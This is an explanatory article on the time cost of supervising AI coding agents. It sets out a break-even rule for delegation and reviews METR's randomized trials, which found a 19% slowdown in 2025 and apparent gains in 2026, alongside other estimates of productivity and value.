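# When supervising an unreliable AI agent costs more than doing the work yourself

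## What it costs to supervise an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps with limited human input. A person still has to tell it what to do, wait for the result, check it and fix any mistakes. The time this takes the person is the supervision cost. Handing over a task saves time only if the supervision cost, plus the time lost when the agent fails outright, is less than the time the person would need to do the task by hand.

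Most of the evidence comparing supervising an agent with doing the work yourself comes from software development, where agents spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of developers in a 2025 Stack Overflow survey used agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. The paper's own survey of 203 agent users, run in August and September 2026, suggests that developers make this comparison themselves. When asked when they choose to work without an agent, 59% named tasks that are faster or easier to do alone, and 38% named tasks where guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the work itself.

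Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, use "agent" only for software that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goal, and they exclude tools that only complete the line a developer is typing. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, describes a repeating cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying. For example, a developer might ask the agent to fix some failing tests, which are small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended. The agent may run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The developer can interrupt at any point. Otherwise the agent stops when the task appears complete or when it needs more information. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that each further prompt starts another round under the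 person's direction.

Developers usually add finished code to a shared project through a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it is merged. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a developer typically makes the change in an isolated copy of the project, opens the pull request, discusses and revises it with colleagues, and merges it once the reviews and any required automated checks are done. A human reviewer reads the change and then comments, approves it or requests changes, and the project's administrators can require approval before merging, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. Agents can also use pull requests. The agent described in GitHub's *Ask Copilot coding agent to make changes in any pull request* (2025) works in the background and then requests a review from the person who delegated the task.

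### The parts of supervision cost

A person supervising an agent spends time instructing it, waiting for it, and checking and repairing its work. If the agent fails and a person does the task after all, that fallback takes time too.

To instruct their agents, the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 wrote files of standing instructions as well as prompts, drafted plans with the agent, and cut large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. They often could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed. For *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar codebase in March 2026. Writing prompts took 11% to 18% of the session, depending on which of four groups a developer fell into, though two groups contained only one person each.

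Time spent waiting for an agent is harder to count, because people use it differently. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent run, hoping to catch mistakes early, and tended to feel that the time was wasted. Eleven switched to other work at least sometimes, which fragmented their attention. Nobody could predict whether a run would end in seconds or much later. In the recordings by Qiao and colleagues, watching the agent took 11% to 38% of the session. People who watch the agent may still need to check its work afterwards. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts, and read the changes or the agent's explanation of them after 75% of its responses. Dhanorkar and colleagues, however, found that developers rarely watched at all,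 and suspect that this is because their interviewees handed over small tasks that finished quickly.

Developers usually have to understand an agent's code to check whether it is right. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, the highest figure for any of ten supervision activities. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees compared the job to reading someone else's handwriting.

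Fixing the mistakes that checking finds creates more checking, because an agent told to fix one thing may change others. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) describes a project that ran from May to July 2026 and took about 65 hours of active time. Of the 317 substantive human messages to the agent, 57 (18%) corrected an agent mistake. This count doesn't show how much time the corrections took, since one may take ten seconds or an afternoon. Some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent that had gone off course did not work well, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started over.

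Supervising an agent takes the most time when the agent fails and the person then has to do the whole task by hand. A developer in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the code and wrote the solution by hand. Developers in that study accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs.

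The relative sizes of these parts are not well measured. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a survey of technical staff at the software company JetBrains, which drew 67 usable answers about how coding agents had lost them time. Wrong or poor output came up in 49% of the answers, trouble with setup, outages and usage limits in 24%, prompting and steering in 21%, and verification in 18%. One respondent described a point at which "time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings". But in 91% of evaluations, respondents reported that the agent had saved them time that week. These are recollections from staff at a company that sells AI coding tools, but they are a reason not to treat a list of ways agents lose time as proof of a net loss.

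### The break-even rule

Take a task that a person can do in C minutes. Instructing the agent takes s minutes, checking its output takes v minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Assume for now that the person catches every failure and then redoes the task from scratch. The expected human time is then s + v + (1 − p)C, because the person always instructs and checks, and does the full task in the share of cases where the agent fails. Delegation pays when

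s + v + (1 − p)C < C

which simplifies to

p > (s + v)/C.

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability, the success rate above which handing over the task takes less human time than doing it oneself. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from professional work tasks, uses nearly the same sum for a workflow in which experts try the model once and do the job themselves if the result is not good enough. It adds the model's running time, which the rule above ignores, to the review time and the expected time spent redoing the work, but leaves out the time spent writing instructions.

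For a 60-minute task with 5 minutes of instruction, the result depends heavily on how long checking takes:

| Checking time | Break-even reliability | Expected time if the agent succeeds 50% of the time | Expected time if it succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | one third | 50 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 40 minutes | three quarters | 75 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 100% | 90 minutes | 66 minutes |

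If checking takes 55 minutes or more, delegation never saves time, because even a faultless agent would take the full hour to supervise. In the table, raising the success rate from 50% to 90% saves 24 minutes per task, and cutting the checking time from 40 minutes to 15 saves 25. An agent can therefore save time on work that is quick to check but waste it on work that is slow to check, even if its success rate is the same on both.

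After one failure, many people try again with a new prompt instead of doing the work themselves. *The Futzing Fraction*, by the programmer Glyph (2025), builds a rule around that habit. It counts the time to write a prompt, wait and check the result, plus the vendor's fee converted into minutes, for each attempt, and a success takes 1/p attempts on average. If waiting and fees are negligible, delegating saves time when (s + v)/p is less than C, which is the same threshold as before. The formula that Patwardhan and colleagues give for trying a fixed number of times before doing the work yourself also leads to this threshold. Retrying therefore enlarges the gain or loss from delegating but doesn't change which one it is. With 20 minutes of supervision per attempt on the 60-minute task, an agent that succeeds half the time takes 50 minutes on average with one attempt and 40 with unlimited attempts,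 while one that succeeds a quarter of the time takes 65 minutes and 80. This holds only if every attempt takes the same time and has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people improve their prompts and review faster as they go, so later attempts should do somewhat better.

In Glyph's example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt with the agent takes 5 minutes of prompting, 1 of waiting and 5 of checking. Using the agent takes slightly less time than working by hand if one attempt in four succeeds, but more if only one in five does. Glyph chose those numbers to favor the AI and doubts that people can estimate the real ones. People remember four hours saved better than ten minutes lost on a useless answer, so they will tend to underestimate the checking time and overestimate the success rate. Glyph offers no measurements of this bias, but it is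 a good reason to time tasks rather than rely on memory.

### What the rule leaves out

The break-even rule's least realistic assumption is that the person catches every failure. In the economic model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), for instance, a worker decides how hard to check and redoes the task only after detecting an error, so errors can go unnoticed. The break-even rule doesn't count missed errors, so it makes a person who barely checks look very efficient. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their own calculation omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh many hours saved.

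Partly usable output lowers the break-even reliability. If a failed attempt takes only 20 minutes to repair, including the second check, the 60-minute task with 40 minutes of checking breaks even at a reliability of one quarter instead of three quarters. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on whether the agent's failed attempts are typically almost finished or have to be discarded. The rule also treats p as fixed, although failure rates rise with task length.

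The rule leaves out waiting time, which is correct if the person does equally useful work in the meantime. If they sit and watch instead, ten minutes of waiting would raise the threshold in the first row of the table from one third to one half. Interviews by Pu and colleagues suggest that most cases fall between these two, since people get other things done while they wait but come back with their attention scattered.

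Some developers fill the wait by running several agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers at a Microsoft research group, chosen for their experience with this, and found that three simultaneous sessions was the most common setup. Running agents in parallel recovers idle time, but it adds the work of dividing up tasks, preventing conflicting edits and noticing which agent has stalled or is waiting for an answer. Long and colleagues then built a tool to help with this and tested it with 16 developers. Throughput on short coding tasks rose by 63%, but the participants did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents. Each task also still takes human time to instruct and check. If supervision takes 20 minutes per task, one person can handle three tasks an hour however many agents are running, and fewer once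 some of them fail.

The rule counts only one person's time, but an agent's work may also take up other people's time. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of those who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. People also consider things other than time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. Half of the developers reported both that agents had reduced their workload and that at least five of the ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

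### How researchers measure the effect

To put real numbers into the rule, researchers have to compare work done with AI to similar work done without it. In a randomized trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the AI, so any systematic difference in the results comes from the AI and not from who chose to use it. A staggered difference-in-differences study estimates a tool's effect by comparing those who have adopted it with those who have not yet, before and after adoption. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. A selection effect distorts results when the people or tasks left out of a study differ from those in it. Wu and colleagues, for example, surveyed only current users of coding agents, so their results leave out developers who tried agents and gave up on them.

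## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers

In a randomized trial run mostly in February and March 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI than when they could not. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The result describes the tools of that time, and METR (2026) believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026. Few other studies have both timed real work with and without AI and asked the same people how much time they thought AI had saved them.

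### How METR ran the trial

The developers all contributed regularly to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The projects were about ten years old on average and contained more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR assigned the tasks by simulated coin flip only after this, so the assignment could not influence how developers defined them. Of the 246 tasks they completed, 136 allowed AI and 110 did not. On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it would not help. On the others, they could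 use search engines but no generative AI. They reported their working time on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for, but not time spent waiting for review.

Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Cursor suggested code as they typed, answered questions in a chat window, and offered an agent that could search the project, edit files and run commands. Developers used the agent on 55% of AI-allowed tasks and the chat on 48%. The trial therefore measured a mixture of AI tools, not agents alone. Newman (2025) notes in *Not So Fast* that none of the participants had adopted Claude Code or similar agents, because these were so new.

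To estimate the effect of AI, METR fitted this equation to the data:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. AI equals 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty, and ε covers everything else that affected the time. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. METR estimated a 19% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A simple comparison of average times would have given a 34% increase, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast 116 minutes for them without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest.

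### What people believed about the speedup

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. METR had nonetheless described the projects and the developers' experience to them and offered to pay more for accurate answers.

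METR considers this misjudgment better established than the slowdown. In a post about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) says the confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero but stays far from the time savings that people forecast or remembered. It also expected the misjudgment to appear in more settings than the slowdown. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) cites the gap of about 40 percentage points as a reason to distrust self-reported productivity.

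Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found a similar pattern when they reviewed studies of AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. Effects were mostly positive where researchers had asked developers for their opinions, but objective measurements and statistically tested results included considerably more neutral and negative findings. The 2025 trial also supports Glyph's suspicion that people overestimate what they gain from AI, although it does not confirm that selective memory is the cause.

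One possible reason for the misjudgment is that working with AI took less effort. Some developers said it did, though at least one noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps because they valued the ease even on tasks where they lost time. That preference wouldn't explain why they believed they had been faster.

The developers' forecasts tracked how long tasks really took, with correlations of 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for the others. They could also tell to some extent which tasks suited AI. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where they expected AI to save more time, and it disappeared where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. Because using AI was optional, a developer who judged every task correctly would have lost no time on average from having it available. The slowdown suggests that the developers used AI on many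 tasks where supervising it took more time than it saved.

### Where the time went

METR's staff and contractors labeled 143 hours of screen recordings to find out how developers spent their time. After METR removed faulty recordings and those that did not match the reported times, 74 tasks remained, and developers could use AI on 44 of them. When they could use AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they spent some of their time writing prompts, about 4% waiting for output, and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. They were also idle slightly more of the time.

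These percentages are shares of a longer total. On a task that takes 119 minutes instead of 100, 9% is about 11 minutes and 4% is about 5. After adjusting for the longer total, Newman concluded that developers spent about as long as before on testing and debugging. They saved some time on research and writing code, but prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than they had saved.

The 9% probably understates the time spent on checking. When developers ran tests on code that the AI had written, the people labeling the recordings counted this as testing, not as reviewing AI output. The labelers also started with shorter recordings to get through more of them, so many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing, and the percentages may not hold for those tasks.

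Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. By the break-even rule, an AI with a 44% success rate saves time only if instructing it and checking its output take less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand. This is a rough guide because the acceptance rate counts individual outputs rather than whole tasks and, according to Newman, includes the suggestions that appear as developers type.

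Developers also had to work on the AI-generated code they accepted. In the exit survey, 75% reported reading every line of the code they used, all reported having to modify it, and 56% reported often having to make major changes. Thorough checking was normal for these projects, which had strict standards for contributions. The developers said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, and METR saw no obvious drop in quality when they used AI. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes for AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

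### Which explanations involve supervision

METR examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. It found evidence that five contributed and that six did not, and could not determine whether the other ten did. The five likely contributors affect different parts of the break-even rule, p > (s + v)/C.

| Likely contributor | Evidence from the trial | Part of the rule affected |
|---|---|---|
| Too much optimism about AI | Developers expected to save 24% of their time | The decision to use AI |
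| Developers knew their projects well | The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task | Less time by hand (C) |
| Large and complex projects | Developers described AI making stray edits elsewhere in the code | Fewer successes (p), more checking (v) |
| Unreliable output | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of outputs | Fewer successes (p), more checking (v) |
| Unwritten knowledge | Developers knew things about the code that the AI did not | Fewer successes (p), more instruction (s) |

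Three of the five factors directly concern supervision. Unreliable output takes time to check and repair. AI also makes more mistakes in large projects, where a stray edit is harder to find. Unwritten knowledge makes AI harder to instruct. One developer gave the example of a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions. Someone who knows this can leave the line alone, but must remember to explain it to an AI.

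Familiarity with the project instead makes working without AI faster. In the previous section's example, 20 minutes of supervision on an hour-long task put the break-even reliability at one third. For an expert who could do the same task in half an hour, it would be two thirds. Expertise should also make checking faster, which would offset part of this increase. In the trial, however, AI slowed developers more on tasks of a kind they had done before and on tasks for which they needed little documentation.

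Of the ten unsettled factors, those most closely related to supervision are waiting for output, extra work after review and unskilled use of the tools. Several others concern the experiment itself. For example, AI may have led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task when AI was available, but this difference was not statistically significant, and longer code does not necessarily do more. Developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were also slowed down less than the rest, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

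The trial also provided evidence against several simpler explanations for the slowdown. Reviewers of the recordings found that developers had used AI on most of the tasks that allowed it, and on only 3 of the 54 recorded tasks that prohibited it. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Developers who finished every assigned task were 21% slower with AI. METR found a 25% slowdown when it measured time by the length of the recordings, and a 24% slowdown when it used reported times for the same tasks.

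METR warns that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about any single factor. The table lists plausible causes of the 19% slowdown but does not show how much each contributed.

### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, but METR randomized tasks instead of people, so the developers worked under both conditions and the result does not depend on which group a few unusually fast people landed in. AI slowed down about three quarters of the developers. The confidence interval became somewhat wider when METR accounted for how much the result might vary with a different set of developers. Its lower end was originally only +2%, so it would take little widening to include zero. The data are much stronger evidence against a time saving of 20% or more than for a slowdown of any particular size.

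Another common objection is that the developers had not learned to use the tools. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that 56% of them had never used Cursor and suggested that getting much out of AI takes more practice than most people expect. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper on the trial, replied that earlier studies had found gains among developers with no more experience of their tools. More than 90% of the participants had also used AI chatbots, and most knew the editor Cursor is based on. Rush added that long experience with AI might make people slower without it, so AI would appear to save more time even if it had not become more useful.

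The trial provides little data on how practice with AI affected developers' speed. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference to the slowdown. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours with Cursor was roughly 25% faster with AI. After METR published the paper, a second developer said they had understated their experience, and including that person's tasks brings the estimated speedup for the over-50-hours group to about zero. In the talk *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Becker (2025), a co-author of the paper, accepts that other participants may have understated their experience too, and that developers could need a period of learning before they see any gain. Lack of practice may therefore have contributed to the slowdown, and the trial provides almost no evidence about people with hundreds of hours of experience.

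Some developers may also have used AI more than they normally would because they were in a study. Newman reports that they described themselves as using it normally on only 70 of the 246 tasks, experimenting with it on 119, and using it as much as possible on 57. The slowdown was smaller among those who used AI normally, but they were still not faster with it.

The setting was also difficult for AI, since the developers were experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards. METR agrees, and writes that its results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial offers little evidence of this. One developer thought that a task involving an unfamiliar tool would have taken three more hours without AI, but the trial gives reason to doubt such estimates. Becker also described an unpublished hackathon in which half of the teams, chosen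 at random, could use AI to build new projects. Judges scored those teams about four percentile points higher, a small and very noisy difference. Becker argues that mature projects matter even if they are unusual, because important work that AI does not speed up can hold back everything that depends on it.

The developers also chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, the participant Ruby Bloom describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended projects were also hard to fit into the study, even though AI might have helped more with them. The result may therefore not apply to the rest of the developers' work, although this selection does not bias the comparison between submitted tasks, since METR randomized those.

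Another reader commenting on Bloom's post objected that hourly pay rewards slow work. Hourly pay could explain the slowdown only if it slowed developers more on AI-allowed tasks than on the others, and there is no obvious reason why it would. METR had considered paying for each completed task, but feared that developers would split up their tasks or lower their standards.

### Earlier trials that found gains

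Several earlier experiments had found that AI made developers faster. In a controlled experiment reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), developers wrote a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as they typed, finished 55.8% faster. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial at a large company in which AI made developers 21% faster on a task.

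METR calls the tasks in both experiments artificial. The web server was a standard exercise, and AI models had probably been trained on many similar programs. Developers could see the automated tests that the server had to pass, so they could check the AI's code quickly. Nobody had years of experience with the code, and it did not have to fit into a large existing project. By the break-even rule, these conditions favor AI because C is high relative to the time needed to instruct the AI and check its work.

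*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) is harder to dismiss because its three field experiments covered ordinary work at companies. Among 4,867 developers, those with access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%, about as wide as METR's. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it, which fits METR's finding that AI helped least where developers already knew the work well.

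Another difference is that Cui and colleagues counted completed pull requests, while METR timed tasks that developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI. The count can rise because developers get more done or because they divide the same work into smaller pieces, so it is weaker evidence of time saved. There is no sign, however, that splitting accounts for the whole 26% increase.

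The type of tool may matter as well. A code-completion assistant suggests a few words or lines where the developer is already working. The developer writes no separate instructions, usually needs only seconds to check a short suggestion, and can ignore a bad one by continuing to type. Because s and v are close to zero, even a tool whose suggestions are often wrong can save time. An agent that edits several files needs instructions and a more careful review, and its failures can take much longer to find and undo.

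This difference could help reconcile the results, but METR's trial cannot test it. Developers used code completion alongside the agent and chat on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks, and METR did not measure each tool's effect separately. Completion may have saved them time that they lost using the other tools.

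## What happened when the trial was repeated with newer agents

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial, as coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. This time, AI appeared to speed developers up. Those who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time per task when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable evidence of AI's effect at the time, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

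Researchers have since looked for ways to estimate the effect without requiring anyone to give up AI. Most of these methods produce much larger figures, partly because they don't measure time saved on a fixed set of tasks.

### How the second trial differed from the first

The basic design stayed the same, but the sample grew to 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and history). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, newer and less mature. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

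If AI helps most in small, new projects, the new recruits should have gained more than the returning developers. Their estimated gain was smaller, but this is weak evidence against the idea. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the interval for the returning developers is wide enough to contain the whole interval for the new recruits.

The 19% slowdown and the 18% saving also aren't directly comparable, because the first covers 16 developers and the second covers only the ten who came back. One developer from the first trial told METR they were torn between providing updated data and their enjoyment of using AI. If the other six stayed away because they enjoy using AI, the 18% estimate leaves out some of the developers most attached to it.

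### Why METR distrusts the result

Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and more developers than before were unwilling to. Those who refused presumably expected the most from AI. METR concludes that the trial underestimates how much time AI saves developers in general. That conclusion assumes that people who expect large savings actually get them. The first trial only partly supports this assumption, because its developers were badly wrong about the average effect but had some sense of which tasks suited AI.

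Among the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. This also makes the estimated saving too small. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take two hours each without AI, and AI cuts one of them to 12 minutes but makes no difference to the others. AI reduces the total from 10 hours to 8.2, a saving of 18%. If the developer withholds the task that AI speeds up, the trial will measure no saving.

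Lower pay probably made both problems worse, because $50 an hour compensates developers less for tedious work than $150 does. It therefore also pushes the estimate towards too small a saving, and it complicates the comparison with the first trial, where higher pay gave developers more reason to accept work without AI. METR still believes that developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI than they had before.

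Some developers also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. A developer might instruct an agent for 10 minutes, spend 30 minutes on another task, and then check the agent's output for 10 minutes. Reporting all 50 minutes would make AI look slower than it was. A figure of 20 minutes would be closer to the truth, but would leave out any time lost on the other task because of switching. The reported time can therefore be too high or too low, and METR calls the time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

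METR judged several other problems to be less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If they tended to abandon the slowest tasks, working by hand would look faster than it was, and the saving from AI would look too small. Others said that having AI affected the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. This would hide part of AI's benefit if their work was more thorough with AI, and exaggerate the benefit if their work was worse.

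METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the time AI saved these developers, meaning that the bias probably makes the saving look smaller than it was. The true saving could still be less than 18% or 4%, because the intervals include a small slowdown on the tasks that developers submitted. METR also notes that the selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, although the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI.

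METR considered running shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to agree to work without AI. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI on everything or on nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. Another option was to give everyone the same task, which would prevent participants from choosing tasks to suit AI.

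### Estimates from transcripts and merged code

A cheaper approach is to estimate how long work already done with AI would have taken by hand. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, produced by seven members of its technical staff. One language model summarized the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the output. METR then divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, and the ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

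An 18% reduction in time means working about 1.2 times as fast, and a 38% reduction, the most favorable end of the trial's interval for returning developers, means about 1.6 times. The smallest individual gain in the transcript study would therefore be close to the top of that interval.

The model's estimates of how long the work would take by hand are probably too high. METR compared them with 34 human estimates and found that the two were typically within a factor of two to three of each other, with the model's mostly longer. The model had no information about the staff's specialties and tended to count a session as successful when someone had simply closed it. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup for particular days, and all of their answers were lower than the calculated figure, even though people in the first trial had overestimated what they gained from AI.

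The time people spent with the agent is uncertain too. METR estimated it by adding up all the 10-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message. This misses periods spent only reading the agent's code, even though checking is a large part of supervision. It also overcounts when a person sends one short message and spends the rest of the 10 minutes on something else. METR did not compare its totals with direct records of people's time.

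The highest figure came from a person who ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR suspects its trials may understate what AI can do, because the developers worked on one task at a time. But the comparison covers only seven people, and the one who ran the most agents may have used the extra ones for less valuable work.

The figures also apply only to work done with Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher works with Claude Code for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the gain over the whole day is 2.5 times instead of 4. METR treats the range of 1.5 to 13 times as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

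Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, applied a similar method to finished code. It examined the pull requests of 41 core contributors to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. Three language models estimated how long each merged change would have taken one engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It spread those hours over the days on which the contributor had saved work on the change, then totaled each person's hours per day. If a day's total exceeds 24 hours, one person could not have done that work by hand in a day.

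| Period | Days of work by contributors | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI highlights the rise from 2% to 8% in a year, but the 2% represents just two days of work. The increase from 1% to 5% around the start of 2026 is based on much more data. It suggests that these contributors' output grew sharply within a few months, although about three quarters of their days still contained less than 12 hours of estimated work.

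The number of days above the 24-hour mark depends heavily on the accuracy of the estimates. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. METR's comparison with human estimates does not help much here, because its model used whole transcripts, while Epoch AI's models used only the code changes and their descriptions. Epoch AI also had no record of when people worked. If someone worked on a change for a week and saved it once, the method would assign the whole week's work to one day. This could inflate the figures in every period, but it would explain the rise only if contributors had changed how they save their work.

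Epoch AI presents its figures as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built differently rather than written the same code by hand.

### Why time saved overstates value gained

When AI makes some tasks much cheaper, people take on work that they would never have done by hand. This is called task substitution. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, describe how it separates time saved from value gained. For each kind of task, let t₀ be the time it takes without AI and t₁ the time it takes with AI. Let x₀ be the number of such tasks a person does before getting AI and x₁ the number afterwards. They define two measures of the speedup, adding up over all kinds of task:

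speedup on old tasks = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀

speedup on new tasks = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁

Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the increase in the value of people's work from using AI lies between two measures. The first is how much faster they could do their old work with AI, and the second is how much longer their present work would take without it. The proof assumes that people divide their time in the most valuable way and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

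Take a developer with 40 hours a week, who can do core tasks or build dashboards that display data:

| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Number per week before AI | Number per week with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core task | 4 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Dashboard | 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The old work took 40 hours and would now take 30, a speedup of 1.33 times. The new work takes 40 hours but would take 128 by hand, a speedup of 3.2 times. Before AI, the developer never gave up five core tasks to build a dashboard, which suggests that a dashboard is worth less than that. With AI, a dashboard takes a third as long as a core task, and the developer builds four a week, so each should be worth at least a third of a core task. If a dashboard is worth half a core task, the week's output has risen from the equivalent of 10 core tasks to 14, an increase in value of 1.4 times, compared with the apparent speedup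 of 3.2 times.

Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people now do in large quantities but would never have done without AI. One of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app took minutes instead of months, but this person had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives examples from METR's work, including building a tool to visualize how a project's tasks depend on one another and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

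In the transcript study, METR examined eight pull requests by one staff member and found that the equivalent of 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. These made up about 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand. Both the transcript study and Epoch AI's estimate start from work people did with AI, so they measure the speedup on new tasks, which is the higher of the two figures. The results of the randomized trials probably fall between the two, because developers chose tasks knowing they might have to do them without AI.

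Counting lines of code causes similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In the simplest of Kwa's economic models, a researcher who spends half their time coding and gets no AI help with other work would produce about 2.8 times as much research (8^0.5). AI may also use more lines for the same purpose. In Kwa's rough analysis of ten developers from the first trial, changes had between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many added lines when the developers could use AI. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic is a gain of about 2.5 times, though other METR staff disagree with the modeling.

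These models also assume that people spend their time where it is most valuable. Kwa doubts this, because writing code with AI can be fun. If the dashboards in the example were worthless, the week's output would have risen by only 20%, which is less than even the speedup on old tasks would suggest.

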